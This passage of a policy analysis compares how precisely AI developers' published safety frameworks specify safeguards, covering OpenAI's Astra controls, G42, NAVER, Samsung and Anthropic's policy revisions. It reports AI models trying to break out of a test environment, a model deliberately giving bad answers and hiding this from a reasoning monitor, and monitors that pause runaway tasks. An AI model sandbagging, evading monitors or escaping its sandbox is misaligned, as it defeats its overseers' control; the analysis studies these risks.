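OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) was much more exact. OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that breaking into one workload would not by itself give access to the internet. Testers could check this by taking over a workload and trying to reach the internet from it. Besides its 30-minute target for raising alerts, OpenAI gave staff 30 minutes to establish conclusively that an alert of the highest priority was a false alarm. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

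That last rule is better than most clauses in the frameworks because it sets a deadline that an auditor could check against the records and makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. But OpenAI put it in a blog post and described it as part of the "current implementation", so the company could change it without revising any policy.

On 1 September OpenAI added the results it wanted the safeguards to achieve. They had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model took without permission. The kind of attack is reasonably clear, but OpenAI gave no figure for "robustly" or "rapidly".

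OpenAI did publish test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave each model a very hard hacking task and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the runs and Astra during none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not publish what scores would have been too low for release.

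OpenAI discloses more about dangerous capabilities than about safeguards. For one virology test, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 31% as the score that suggests a model may have High capability and reports that Astra scored about 56%, so readers can see that the model exceeded that threshold. Readers outside the company can't make the same comparison for the 91.5% safeguard figure.

The system card also describes the protections at release. An Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. While the model works for customers, a monitor reads its reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task that appears to go beyond what the user asked for. Because the monitor runs alongside the model instead of approving each step first, OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

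The safeguards also depend on vetting users. In tests, Astra wrote a working demonstration of an exploit 2.4% of the time with ordinary access and 92% of the time with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. A criminal who obtained an approved account would therefore get far more help with exploits without a jailbreak. OpenAI requires extra account security for individual members, but the card does not include a test of how easily an impostor could win approval.

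#### What a reader of version 2 could have predicted

Suppose someone in April 2025 had tried to work out from version 2 what OpenAI would do about a model like Astra.

| Safeguard in August and September 2026 | Closest wording in version 2 | Could a reader have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifiers against jailbreaks | The "robustness" claim | Yes, but not how well they had to work |
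| Advanced cyber abilities for approved users only | The "trust-based access" claim | Yes, but not who would qualify |
| Encrypted weights and isolated networks | Security practices for High capability | Yes, but not how much stricter they would become |
| Monitoring of all Astra's tool use inside the company | A claim that AI and human oversight "detects and prevents" harm | The method, but not the coverage or the 30-minute rule |
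| An alignment evaluation before internal use | The "value alignment" claim | The subject, but not its use as a barrier |
| A monitor that can stop customers' tasks | A general requirement to withstand misaligned models | Only vaguely |
| A partial pause in training | "Halt further development" | They would probably have expected a longer and more complete stop |

The reader could have predicted the kinds of safeguard quite well. Version 2 required OpenAI's approach to Critical models to withstand both malicious people and misaligned models, the two dangers that OpenAI addressed 17 months later. But the right kinds are fairly easy to list, since almost every developer uses refusals, monitoring and encryption. The reader could not have judged whether OpenAI's safeguards would be strong enough, because version 2 set no standard for their strength.

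Readers of Version 2 would have been most surprised by how quickly the release came. The document describes Critical models as posing "severe dangers" and calls for "extreme caution". It permits a release once the safeguards are sufficient, but few readers would have expected one within a month.

### The argument over specifying in advance

Anthropic justifies waiting by saying that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model is dangerous, or which measures will make it safe. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for leaving its security measures unspecified. Both companies argue that a list written too early would probably be wrong.

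Astra provides some good evidence for leaving safeguards to be specified later. In 2025, a developer might naturally have promised to read a Critical model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. By September 2026, this method was less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and includes less incriminating information in it.

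In one test, OpenAI told each model to deliberately give bad answers to questions about dangerous subjects and to hide this from a monitor that could see only its reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Because the models were told to deceive, the test measures Astra's ability to hide its mistakes rather than its tendency to do so. Still, a company that had promised in 2025 to read the chain of thought could have kept that promise even as reading it became a much less effective safeguard.

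Figures can also go out of date. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for developing exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. OpenAI is also retiring two of the three evaluations it had used for Critical biological capability. A pass mark tied to any of these tests would have needed replacing within about a year and a half.

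SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, objects that when companies leave safeguards unspecified, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies are prepared until the risk has arrived. In the Astra case, for example, experts who wanted to criticise OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models had nothing definite to criticise until August 2026, when OpenAI had already trained a model that might need them.

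The Hugging Face attack also supports SaferAI's position. OpenAI disclosed afterwards that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. If the framework had specified this coverage, an outsider might have pointed out the gap before the attack, though that is impossible to know, since OpenAI's own staff evidently thought the coverage was adequate. OpenAI strengthened its controls only after its models had attacked another company.

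Anthropic's reason applies mainly to methods and SaferAI's objection mainly to what outsiders can check, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. A company can state early what result a safeguard must achieve and leave the method open. Suppose OpenAI had written in 2025 that when it instructs a model to deceive its overseers, its monitoring must catch at least 95% of the attempts. That requirement would not have depended on the chain of thought or on any one benchmark, and OpenAI would have had to report that a monitor with an 11% success rate was not enough. It could then have switched to another method, such as a monitor that sees a model's actions as well as its reasoning. A monitor of that kind caught every attack when Astra attacked a planted target.

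Stating a result early is also difficult, because nobody in 2025 could be sure that 95% was the right figure, or even achievable. A company that set the figure too high might have to stop work for little benefit. It could publicly revise the figure and give its reasons, and the slight embarrassment of doing so is part of the value of writing the figure down.

Anthropic accepts part of SaferAI's objection, acknowledging that its flexible approach "creates a challenge" because one developer's idea of a good safety argument may be very different from another's. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. An expert reviewer could make up for a vague clause by judging the actual safeguards, including details that a company can't publish. But the reviewer would need enough time to find problems and enough authority to delay a release. Twenty-seven days is short for examining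 new monitoring, network controls and access checks, especially while the company is still building them.

For biology, OpenAI still has a chance to specify its safeguards before a model reaches the Critical threshold. Astra scored below that threshold on all four of the new biological evaluations, and OpenAI reports that it has begun preparing for a model that crosses it. The company is developing four scenarios of how an attack might happen, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts that added to its list of possible safeguards. It has not published that list. If it published in advance the results those safeguards must achieve, outside biologists could criticise them while there was still time to change them.

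## The frameworks of companies in the UAE, South Korea and China

Seven signatories of the Seoul commitments are based in the UAE, South Korea or China. They have published far less about their safeguards than the seven developers compared so far. However, G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has described in advance the attackers its strongest safeguards should withstand. According to METR, four of the seven signatories had no framework in December 2025: the Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

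| Company | Country | Published framework |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | One, from February 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | None in December 2025, uncertain since then |
| NAVER | South Korea | One from June 2024, and a rewrite from July 2026 |
| Samsung | South Korea | One, undated, for AI that runs on its devices |
| Zhipu AI | China | None in December 2025, uncertain since then |
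| MiniMax | China | None in December 2025, uncertain since then |
| 01.AI | China | None in December 2025, uncertain since then |

### G42's two scales

G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* has two scales of four levels each. Deployment Mitigation Levels address misuse by customers, including through jailbreaks, while Security Mitigation Levels address theft of model weights and sensitive data. To keep the two problems separate, G42 assumes that nobody has broken into its systems when it sets a deployment level.

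The table shows the attacker at each level, in the words METR quotes from the full framework, and the measures G42 lists in its own summary.

| Level | Misuse: what to resist | Misuse: measures | Theft: what to resist | Theft: measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing stated | Basic safeguards | Nothing stated | None, and G42 might release the model openly |
| 2 | "A determined actor" | Real-time monitoring, prompt filtering, detection of unusual behaviour | "A malicious individual or organization", including state-sponsored ones | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
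| 3 | "Sophisticated attempts" | Red-teaming, phased release, adversarial testing | "Concerted attempts, with support from state programs" | Encryption, access controls involving several people, zero-trust architecture |
| 4 | "Concerted attempts, with support from state programs" | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Concerted attempts with support from state programs" | "Maximum security measures" |

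The columns on what to resist contain outcome standards, and most of the entries beside them are named measures. At level 4, G42 names no measures and uses only the adjective "maximum". This omission is less serious because G42 still describes the attacker.

G42's misuse scale rises fairly steadily, from one determined person to a government-backed operation. Level 2 is the most specific because G42 lists what the attacker should be unable to do. A determined user should not be able to "reliably elicit" advice on weapons of mass destruction, or use the model to automate powerful cyberattacks.

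The same sentence also covers fraud material and misinformation, where its standard is nearly impossible to meet. For example, a model asked to write a reminder about an unpaid invoice usually can't tell whether the user actually did the work. If G42 applied the sentence literally, almost no chatbot would reach level 2. If G42 applies it loosely, outsiders can't know which parts it enforces.

G42's security requirements hardly rise above level 2. That level, which G42 calls "intermediate", already requires that a state-sponsored organisation be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights. Levels 3 and 4 describe the same attacker in almost the same words. The main difference is that level 3 also protects "key algorithmic secrets" and level 4 does not, so on paper the maximum level is slightly narrower than level 3. If a hired team tried to steal the weights and failed, nobody could tell from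 the wording whether G42 had reached level 3 or level 4.

Read literally, G42's level 2 requires more than Anthropic's ASL-3, which, in the edition METR quotes, covers state-sponsored programs only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. G42 probably did not mean this, and the sentence about state sponsors seems to be loosely drafted. The level 2 measures seem meant for attacks by a competent criminal. Two of the three listed, red-teaming and simulated attacks, only find weaknesses. In the summary, encryption doesn't appear until level 3, whereas Amazon describes it as part of ordinary operations.

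The security measures at level 3 are more substantial. They include a zero-trust architecture, in which the system checks the identity and permissions behind every request, even one from inside the company's network. An auditor could confirm that G42 had built this, encrypted the weights, and prevented anyone from accessing them alone.

#### What G42 must do if it falls short

G42 mostly writes that its safeguards "should" reach each level. But under a separate rule, it "must" restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the deployment level the model needs, and "must" pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the security level.

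Giving each failure its own consequence is a good idea. Unlike Amazon's rule against deployment, a pause in development at least stops the company from making the model's weights more valuable to steal. The framework's rule on deployment is vaguer, because "restricted" could mean a release to ten approved hospitals or to everyone outside one country.

The rule also depends on G42 deciding correctly which level a model needs, and some of the wording that defines the levels is circular. Security level 2 is for models with "capabilities requiring controlled access", a phrase that doesn't specify which capabilities require it. G42's biological threshold is much clearer, covering a model that enables someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon, or that helps to design much more damaging new ones. A tester could use harmless laboratory tasks to check whether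 a model meets this threshold, as with Meta's threat scenarios.

When G42 announced the framework in February 2025, it described thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making. The framework has thresholds only for the first two, and G42's summary lists autonomous operation among "potential future additions". The announcement also lets G42 choose between adding safeguards, changing the system's behaviour and limiting deployment. It would be safer to rely on the framework, which is firmer about how G42 will respond when a threshold is reached.

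G42's timeline is also easy to check. The company planned to set up governance and basic security and define capabilities in the first six months, then expand its working safeguards over the next six. If the first phase began with the announcement, both should have ended by February 2026. G42 also promised annual external reviews and a transparency report. It has published a *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and an external reviewer could ask for evidence that each phase finished on time.

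### NAVER's schedule and its guardrails

NAVER runs South Korea's largest search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X family of language models. Its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) addresses two dangers, loss of control and misuse, in very different ways.

NAVER defines loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". It said it would evaluate its frontier systems for this risk every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Anthropic's first framework contained the same two figures.

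NAVER writes, "Our goal is to have AI systems evaluated quarterly." An outsider could easily check whether NAVER keeps to this schedule if it published the dates of its evaluations, but it did not promise to do so. The sentence also states a goal, so missing a quarter would not clearly break a rule.

The sixfold increase is harder to measure, because a model that scores 20% on an exam can't later score 120%. NAVER therefore suggests using the amount of computing power used in training as an indicator. Suppose it trained one model with 10 units of computing power and the next with 50. That is a fivefold increase, so the new model could wait for the next quarterly evaluation. But if NAVER's engineers had meanwhile doubled the efficiency of their training method, the new model would be about as capable as one trained with 100 units in the old way. This would amount to a tenfold increase, but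 it would still not lead to an early evaluation, because the indicator counts only the computing power used.

Even with this flaw, the timetable is much more precise than anything in the document about safeguards. NAVER didn't state which evaluation results would count as a warning of lost control, or what it would do after getting one. It could have kept to its timetable by holding four evaluations in a year, even if the results were all alarming.

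For misuse, NAVER sorted its systems by purpose and by how much they needed guardrails:

- It would release a general-purpose system with a low need for guardrails and then monitor it.
- It would hold back a general-purpose system with a high need until it had taken further safety measures.
- It would open a special-purpose system with a low need only to authorised users.
- It would not deploy a special-purpose system with a high need.

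NAVER's refusal to deploy is plain, although it added that such systems may exist "in theory", and NAVER itself judges how great the need is. It wrote that it "must implement appropriate guardrails" and should deploy a system only if they have "proven effective", but it did not define "appropriate". The technical measures it gave as examples were safety updates to HyperCLOVA X and datasets about Korean culture and society. Those datasets may make a chatbot less offensive to Korean users, but they would do little to keep someone from making a pathogen.

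NAVER comes closer to a usable standard in requiring that a general-purpose system not give people the abilities it reserves for special purposes. A tester could check this by asking the public chatbot a set of restricted biochemistry questions. But NAVER didn't set a pass mark or describe how hard the tester should try to get answers.

#### Differences in the Korean text

The English edition of NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) requires safeguards to have "proven effective", but the Korean edition requires only that NAVER judge the risk to have fallen sufficiently. This difference affects what the company promised, because a customer reading the English text could reasonably ask for evidence that the safeguards work.

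The Korean text makes better sense than the English in its example of a special purpose. NAVER's English example is "biochemical weaponization". Combined with the sorting rules, this seems to give authorised users access to a weapons system with a low need for guardrails. The Korean example is the development of biochemical substances, which could be ordinary drug research, and the text limits access to users with special qualifications. It is reasonable to open a drug-research model only to qualified chemists.

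NAVER also wrote in the Korean edition, but not in the English one, that loss of control is not a type of risk that grows continually as performance improves, though some people think it may arise once systems become advanced enough. This is slightly at odds with the rule that brings the evaluation forward when capability grows sixfold. It suggests that NAVER adopted the timetable partly to answer public concern, and NAVER more or less acknowledges this in the Korean text.

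#### The July 2026 rewrite

NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) contains no evaluation timetable, no category for loss of control and no rule against deploying the riskiest systems. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) describes it as an updated version of the 2024 framework, so the old rules have presumably lapsed. This is not certain, because NAVER does not expressly withdraw them and someone was evidently still maintaining the 2024 document this year. Its cover names the AI Safety Center as its manager, and NAVER set up that center only in March 2026.

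Under the new framework, NAVER manages services instead of models. It says it does so because one model can carry different risks in different services, and because its services now combine its own models with other companies'. This is fair, since a shopping assistant and a medical adviser can run on the same model but need quite different protections, and NAVER has little control over how another company trains a model or stores its weights.

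NAVER again sorts its services, this time by domain, scope and likely impact. The "special domain" consists of areas where companies use "High-Impact AI" as defined in South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. A service in this domain with a high impact gets an impact assessment before launch and continued safety evaluations afterwards. An outsider could check that the assessment took place. The trigger is also unusually solid because it depends on a legal definition that NAVER can't change by itself.

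NAVER promises "safety measures suited to the service context" for low-impact services in the special domain and for high-impact general services. The phrase is about as vague as "appropriate guardrails". After a safety evaluation, NAVER decides whether the service "meets our safety standards", but it doesn't state the standards.

NAVER describes responsibilities in far more detail, but does not say publicly what would lead it to reject a service. Service teams carry out the framework, the AI Safety Center supports them and manages safety across the company, and a committee of the board makes the final decision. A consultation process called CHEC 2.0 connects the teams with the centre. According to Lee, NAVER applied it from design to launch to AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June.

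NAVER's framework fits the everyday harms of a consumer company better than the severe dangers most other frameworks address. It covers threats to life and physical safety, economic value, and people's freedom from unjust discrimination. Helping someone build a biological weapon would clearly threaten life and physical safety, yet NAVER no longer mentions such weapons. A general chatbot that knew a great deal about pathogens could fall outside the special domain, and would then need only measures suited to its context.

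Neither edition of NAVER's framework covers theft of model weights. Of the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed in December 2025, NAVER's was the only one without a clause on it. NAVER's use of outside models explains part of this gap, but the company also trains HyperCLOVA X, whose weights could be stolen as easily as any other company's.

### Samsung's framework for devices

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* applies to on-device AI, which runs on a phone or another consumer product instead of in a data centre. The framework is five pages long and mostly covers record-keeping and testing.

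Samsung checks the quality and privacy of the data it collects and tracks it with data cards, which are short standard descriptions. It does something similar for models. Each model then goes through a safety assessment that uses public benchmarks to measure toxicity, bias and truthfulness. A red team also attacks the model in an isolated environment, so the tests can't disturb Samsung's working products.

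If the tests find a weakness, developers consider remedies such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and adopt "the most appropriate". Samsung then tests again, which is sensible because a remedy can fail. But Samsung compares each model with reference models and sets no score that a model must reach. A model could do better than all the reference models and still give dangerous advice.

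Samsung's framework has no capability thresholds, and it doesn't mention biological weapons or theft of weights. These omissions are easier to defend for models that run on devices than for models in a data centre. A model small enough to run on a phone is probably much less dangerous than the largest ones. Its weights are also already on the customer's phone, so a limit on network traffic or a two-person rule would protect very little. Samsung would instead have to make the weights hard to extract from the phone.

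The Seoul commitments concern frontier models, but Samsung's framework is for devices. METR therefore lists Samsung separately from the twelve companies with published frameworks. If Samsung trained a large model in a data centre, outsiders could not tell from the device framework which extra safeguards to expect.

Samsung's *AI Ethics Principles*, which the company updated in June 2026, apply to all its AI and come closest to a general promise. Samsung writes that it will "strive to ensure appropriate risk prevention" in proportion to the risks. It thus promises only effort, and it decides what is proportionate. Amazon's commitment that it "will apply appropriate safeguards" is firmer.

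### China's signatories and joint texts

Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI had no frameworks on METR's list, so they had no clauses to compare with those of other developers. They may have had safeguards that they didn't publish. But an outsider who wanted to hold one of these companies to a promise under the Seoul process would have only the joint pledge, which includes "robust security controls" for unreleased weights but doesn't define them.

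Even that clause covers little of what these companies do, because Zhipu AI and MiniMax have published the weights of several models for anyone to download. For an open model, a promise to remove dangerous biological knowledge before release would be more useful.

Two Chinese texts come from outside the Seoul process. One is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety. Neither can make commitments for another developer, so the document is advice for a company such as MiniMax unless the company adopts it. The laboratory also develops models and could commit itself to the framework, but it does not do so merely by writing one for others to use.

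China's AI Industry Alliance has organised a set of safety commitments. Companies made these promises themselves, so the commitments have a better claim to be binding, but only on the companies that signed. Like the Seoul pledge, they have to suit many competitors, so they can't easily specify the details of any one company's safeguards. A signatory would still need its own framework to explain which models the commitments cover, what it will do when one becomes dangerous, and how anybody could tell whether it had done enough.

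## How revisions changed the precision of the wording

NAVER dropped its evaluation timetable when it rewrote its framework in July 2026, and several larger developers have also cut or loosened clauses. Some revisions add detail, and a single revision can both add detail and weaken a commitment, for example by defining an attacker more exactly while promising to stop fewer attackers. It therefore helps to check whether each change added or removed a named measure, a figure or a defined result, or made the clause more or less binding.

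Anthropic provides the most material for studying revisions. It published nine editions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, with a changelog that explains many of the changes.

### Anthropic's first rewrite

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, replaced its descriptions of specific ASL-3 safeguards with standards that the safeguards must meet. Anthropic said it wanted to adapt the safeguards as it learned more.

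On a web page the same day, Anthropic described the measures it was planning and said the plans were non-binding. Besides the decoy weights and hardware authentication, it planned software that would let staff computers run only approved programs, and sweeps of its offices for listening devices.

Version 2.0 also removed some figures and one safeguard. Anthropic replaced a figure of 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities in tests with a general duty to match the efforts of likely attackers. It also withdrew a commitment to protect models at ASL-2, the basic level, against distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. It reasoned that models at that level had no dangerous abilities to copy yet, which seems fair.

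### The ASL-3 criteria in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains seven criteria for the ASL-3 deployment standard and four for the security standard. Anthropic had to satisfy all of them before it could claim to have met ASL-3. The last column of the table shows what happened to each criterion in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which completely rewrote the policy in February 2026.

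| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do under version 2.2 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment 1: threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways to misuse the model catastrophically | Moved to the Risk Reports |
| Deployment 2: defence in depth | Build several layers, each meant to catch what the others missed | No longer a separate requirement |
| Deployment 3: red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently | Red-teaming stays, but a similar result is now a recommendation to the industry |
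| Deployment 4: rapid remediation | Show that it would fix jailbreaks before they made an attacker meaningfully more dangerous | Bug bounties and threat intelligence, with no result attached |
| Deployment 5: monitoring | Specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable | Gone |
| Deployment 6: trusted users | Show that other controls gave equivalent assurance when it relaxed safeguards for someone | Access controls stay, without the test of equivalence |
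| Deployment 7: partners' systems | Document how models would meet the criteria on another company's systems | Gone |
| Security 1: threat modelling | Link likely attackers to what they might steal and how | Moved to the Risk Reports |
| Security 2: security frameworks | Follow industry standards on access, supply chains, monitoring and staffing | "A number of noteworthy security controls" |
| Security 3: audits | Plan independent checks, including attacks by renowned experts | Gone, though outsiders review some Risk Reports |
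| Security 4: partners' systems | Document how models would meet the criteria on another company's systems | Gone |

Most of these are outcome standards without a pass mark. Anthropic explains in a footnote to the red-teaming criterion that it leaves out the number of hours and the pass-fail rule because a sensible pass mark depends on its other defences. This is reasonable because a jailbreak that testers find in a week does less harm if the company can fix it within an hour.

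The monitoring criterion partly made up for this. It required Anthropic to decide in advance what evidence would show that its safeguards were working, so Anthropic could not set the standard after seeing the results. OpenAI's framework has no such rule for its efficacy thresholds. The monitoring criterion was perhaps the most useful of the seven to an outside reviewer, and version 3.0 has no equivalent.

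Anthropic listed the attackers its security had to withstand, including hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The list excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. A hired team could work from this list much more easily than from xAI's phrase "motivated non-state actor".

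In the security criteria, Anthropic also wrote that it expected the standard to require "roughly 5-10%" of its employees to work on security or "security-adjacent" tasks. The figure was only an expectation, and "security-adjacent" could cover many jobs, but an auditor could still have asked Anthropic for the percentage.

#### The more concrete level below

Anthropic described ASL-2 more concretely than ASL-3. An appendix to version 2.2 lists disk encryption, visitor logs, security training for all staff, and rules that allow model weights to be stored only on approved systems. According to the appendix, when customers adapted a model with their own data, Anthropic filtered the data for harmful material and tested whether the adapted model still behaved safely.

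These measures had to meet a modest standard. The security system should "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". The wording switches between "must" and "should" with no clear pattern. Anthropic "must" have strict rules about copies of the weights on its networks, but zero-trust features "should" require staff to use approved devices.

Version 3.0 has no such appendix. Anthropic still uses ASL names for the protections on its existing models, but the policy no longer lists what ASL-2 involves. For a model below the weapons threshold, no sentence in the current policy requires Anthropic to encrypt its disks.

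### Which insiders security had to stop

The only substantive change in version 2.2 was to remove some employees from the list of attackers. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access instead of skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A skilled hacker in the marketing department who can't get this access therefore counts as a basic insider. ASL-3 required protection against basic insiders but not sophisticated ones, although sophisticated insiders have a much easier route to the weights.

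The revision made the clause more precise but weaker. An auditor could use Anthropic's access records to determine which employees the clause covered, which the old wording did not allow. But the clause no longer required Anthropic to stop the people best placed to steal a model.

Few readers would have noticed the change in version 2.2, because it is in a footnote. The summary of the security standard is word for word the same as in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), from six weeks earlier. Both describe a company "highly protected" against non-state attackers. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision".

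Anthropic did give reasons. It argued that the danger at its lowest weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak that works on almost any request is more likely to cause this than theft of the model. It added that only a few employees could steal a model. Its other threshold that called for ASL-3 security concerned AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which generally doesn't depend on theft.

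The argument about weapons is not very convincing. An employee who stole the weights could put them online, and many people would then have an unguarded model. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is more likely, but a company can usually fix a jailbreak, whereas it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

### What version 3.0 kept and dropped

The rewrite kept the ASL-3 protections as a baseline that Anthropic "will maintain or improve on". This preserves the controls Anthropic had built by then, but does less to preserve the criteria in the table for judging whether those controls were good enough. Anthropic could keep every classifier running but no longer have to show that realistic attackers rarely get past them.

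Anthropic later removed the most severe clauses of version 2.2. Under that version, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it first had to find temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If that failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers or, if the shortfall was in security, "delete model weights". It would also pause the training of any model of equal or greater ability until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need these steps rarely, but few commitments in any framework are as firm as the one to delete weights.

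Anthropic also changed its commitment to protect against state attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", for a model that dramatically sped up AI progress. Anthropic never specified the measures, but the required result was fairly clear. Version 3.0 recommends a similar result but does not require Anthropic to achieve it.

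Version 2.2 also set a threshold for models that can do the work of a junior researcher. For any model that reached it, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement, two weeks after Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold.

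#### What Anthropic added

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to cover the safeguards on each model and how well they work.

A less noticeable clause requires Anthropic to keep to the safeguards as described in its Risk Reports, or to track and report any noteworthy change. For example, if a report describes a limit of 1 gigabyte a day on outgoing data, Anthropic would have to disclose raising it to 50 gigabytes, provided the change counts as noteworthy. The company can therefore describe its safeguards much more exactly in the reports than in the policy, and outsiders can treat those descriptions as a standard. However, outsiders still depend on Anthropic to decide what is noteworthy and what to redact.

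Anthropic also promised "a significant effort" to match any competitor that adopts a clearly better safeguard at a similar or lower cost. Other companies can raise this outcome standard by improving their safeguards, but Anthropic could keep its promise without meeting the standard.

### The argument over the rewrite

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons that the old structure no longer worked, including a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

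The second reason was that governments had moved slowly, although Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them to act. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that security at level 5, the top of its scale, is "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. That is a good argument against a specific but weak standard, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also cut criteria for ASL-3, a level it says proved feasible at a reasonable cost. Anthropic calls a specific list of controls for future levels "overly rigid", but the monitoring criterion was not a list of controls.

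*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, finds that Anthropic weakened only its commitments about future safeguards and did not lower any existing ones. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewritten policy at first but became more positive after studying it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the assessment, which represents their views and not GovAI's.

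They worry most about losing the implied promise to pause. Under the old policy, a company that released a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public criticism and perhaps the attention of regulators. They doubt that disclosing a high risk in a Risk Report would cause the same reaction. But they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and they point to a footnote in the old policy that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, which in principle already made all its commitments conditional.

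Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not follow. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, because its safeguards then stay at the starting point.

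They conclude that honesty about these limits is better than a promise the company won't keep. This seems right about the pause, but less so about smaller duties that Anthropic could easily have kept. They suggest one such duty, a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Version 2.2 had a rough staffing figure for security, which Anthropic could have turned into a promise instead of deleting.

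They also note that the policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and that Anthropic did not explain why. Under version 2.2, the ASL-3 standards applied to a model that could help a beginner with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current clauses cover only the first two.

### Four revisions in four months

The safeguards Anthropic plans for itself are almost identical in version 3.0 and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The four revisions between April and July mostly changed when duties begin and who sees the evidence.

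| Version | Change | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April | Clarifies the threshold for automated research, and states that Anthropic may pause even when no clause requires it | A clearer trigger, but no new duty to pause |
| 3.2, April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults, request outside review and approve the reviewers | More binding force for the review |
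| 3.3, May | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons | A more exact trigger, probably a higher one |
| 3.4, July | Revises the research threshold again, and limits fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees | A new figure, but fewer guaranteed readers |

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources and expert support. It now covers a model that can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, with "hundreds" given as an example of that number. The new wording is easier to test, but the safeguards could now start later, because a model that halved the time a team needed might have counted as significant help without replacing any specialist.

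Anthropic has removed a number from its research threshold. In version 2.2, it estimated that AI had been advancing by a factor of 35 a year, from 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. Two years' progress in one year would then be a factor of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000. The factor of 3 was an "informal estimate", so the total was less exact than it looked. Anthropic now compares progress with an earlier baseline and gives figures only as an illustration.

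In July Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold merely by keeping progress steady. For example, if the pace of AI progress would have halved without AI researchers and their work restores it, that would not count, because Anthropic wants to catch the start of an acceleration. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic used to share full Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now shares them with at least 200 people, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Other staff still get versions with minimal redactions, and Anthropic now has to disclose at a high level when it redacts the public version.

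### xAI's change from "would" to "may"

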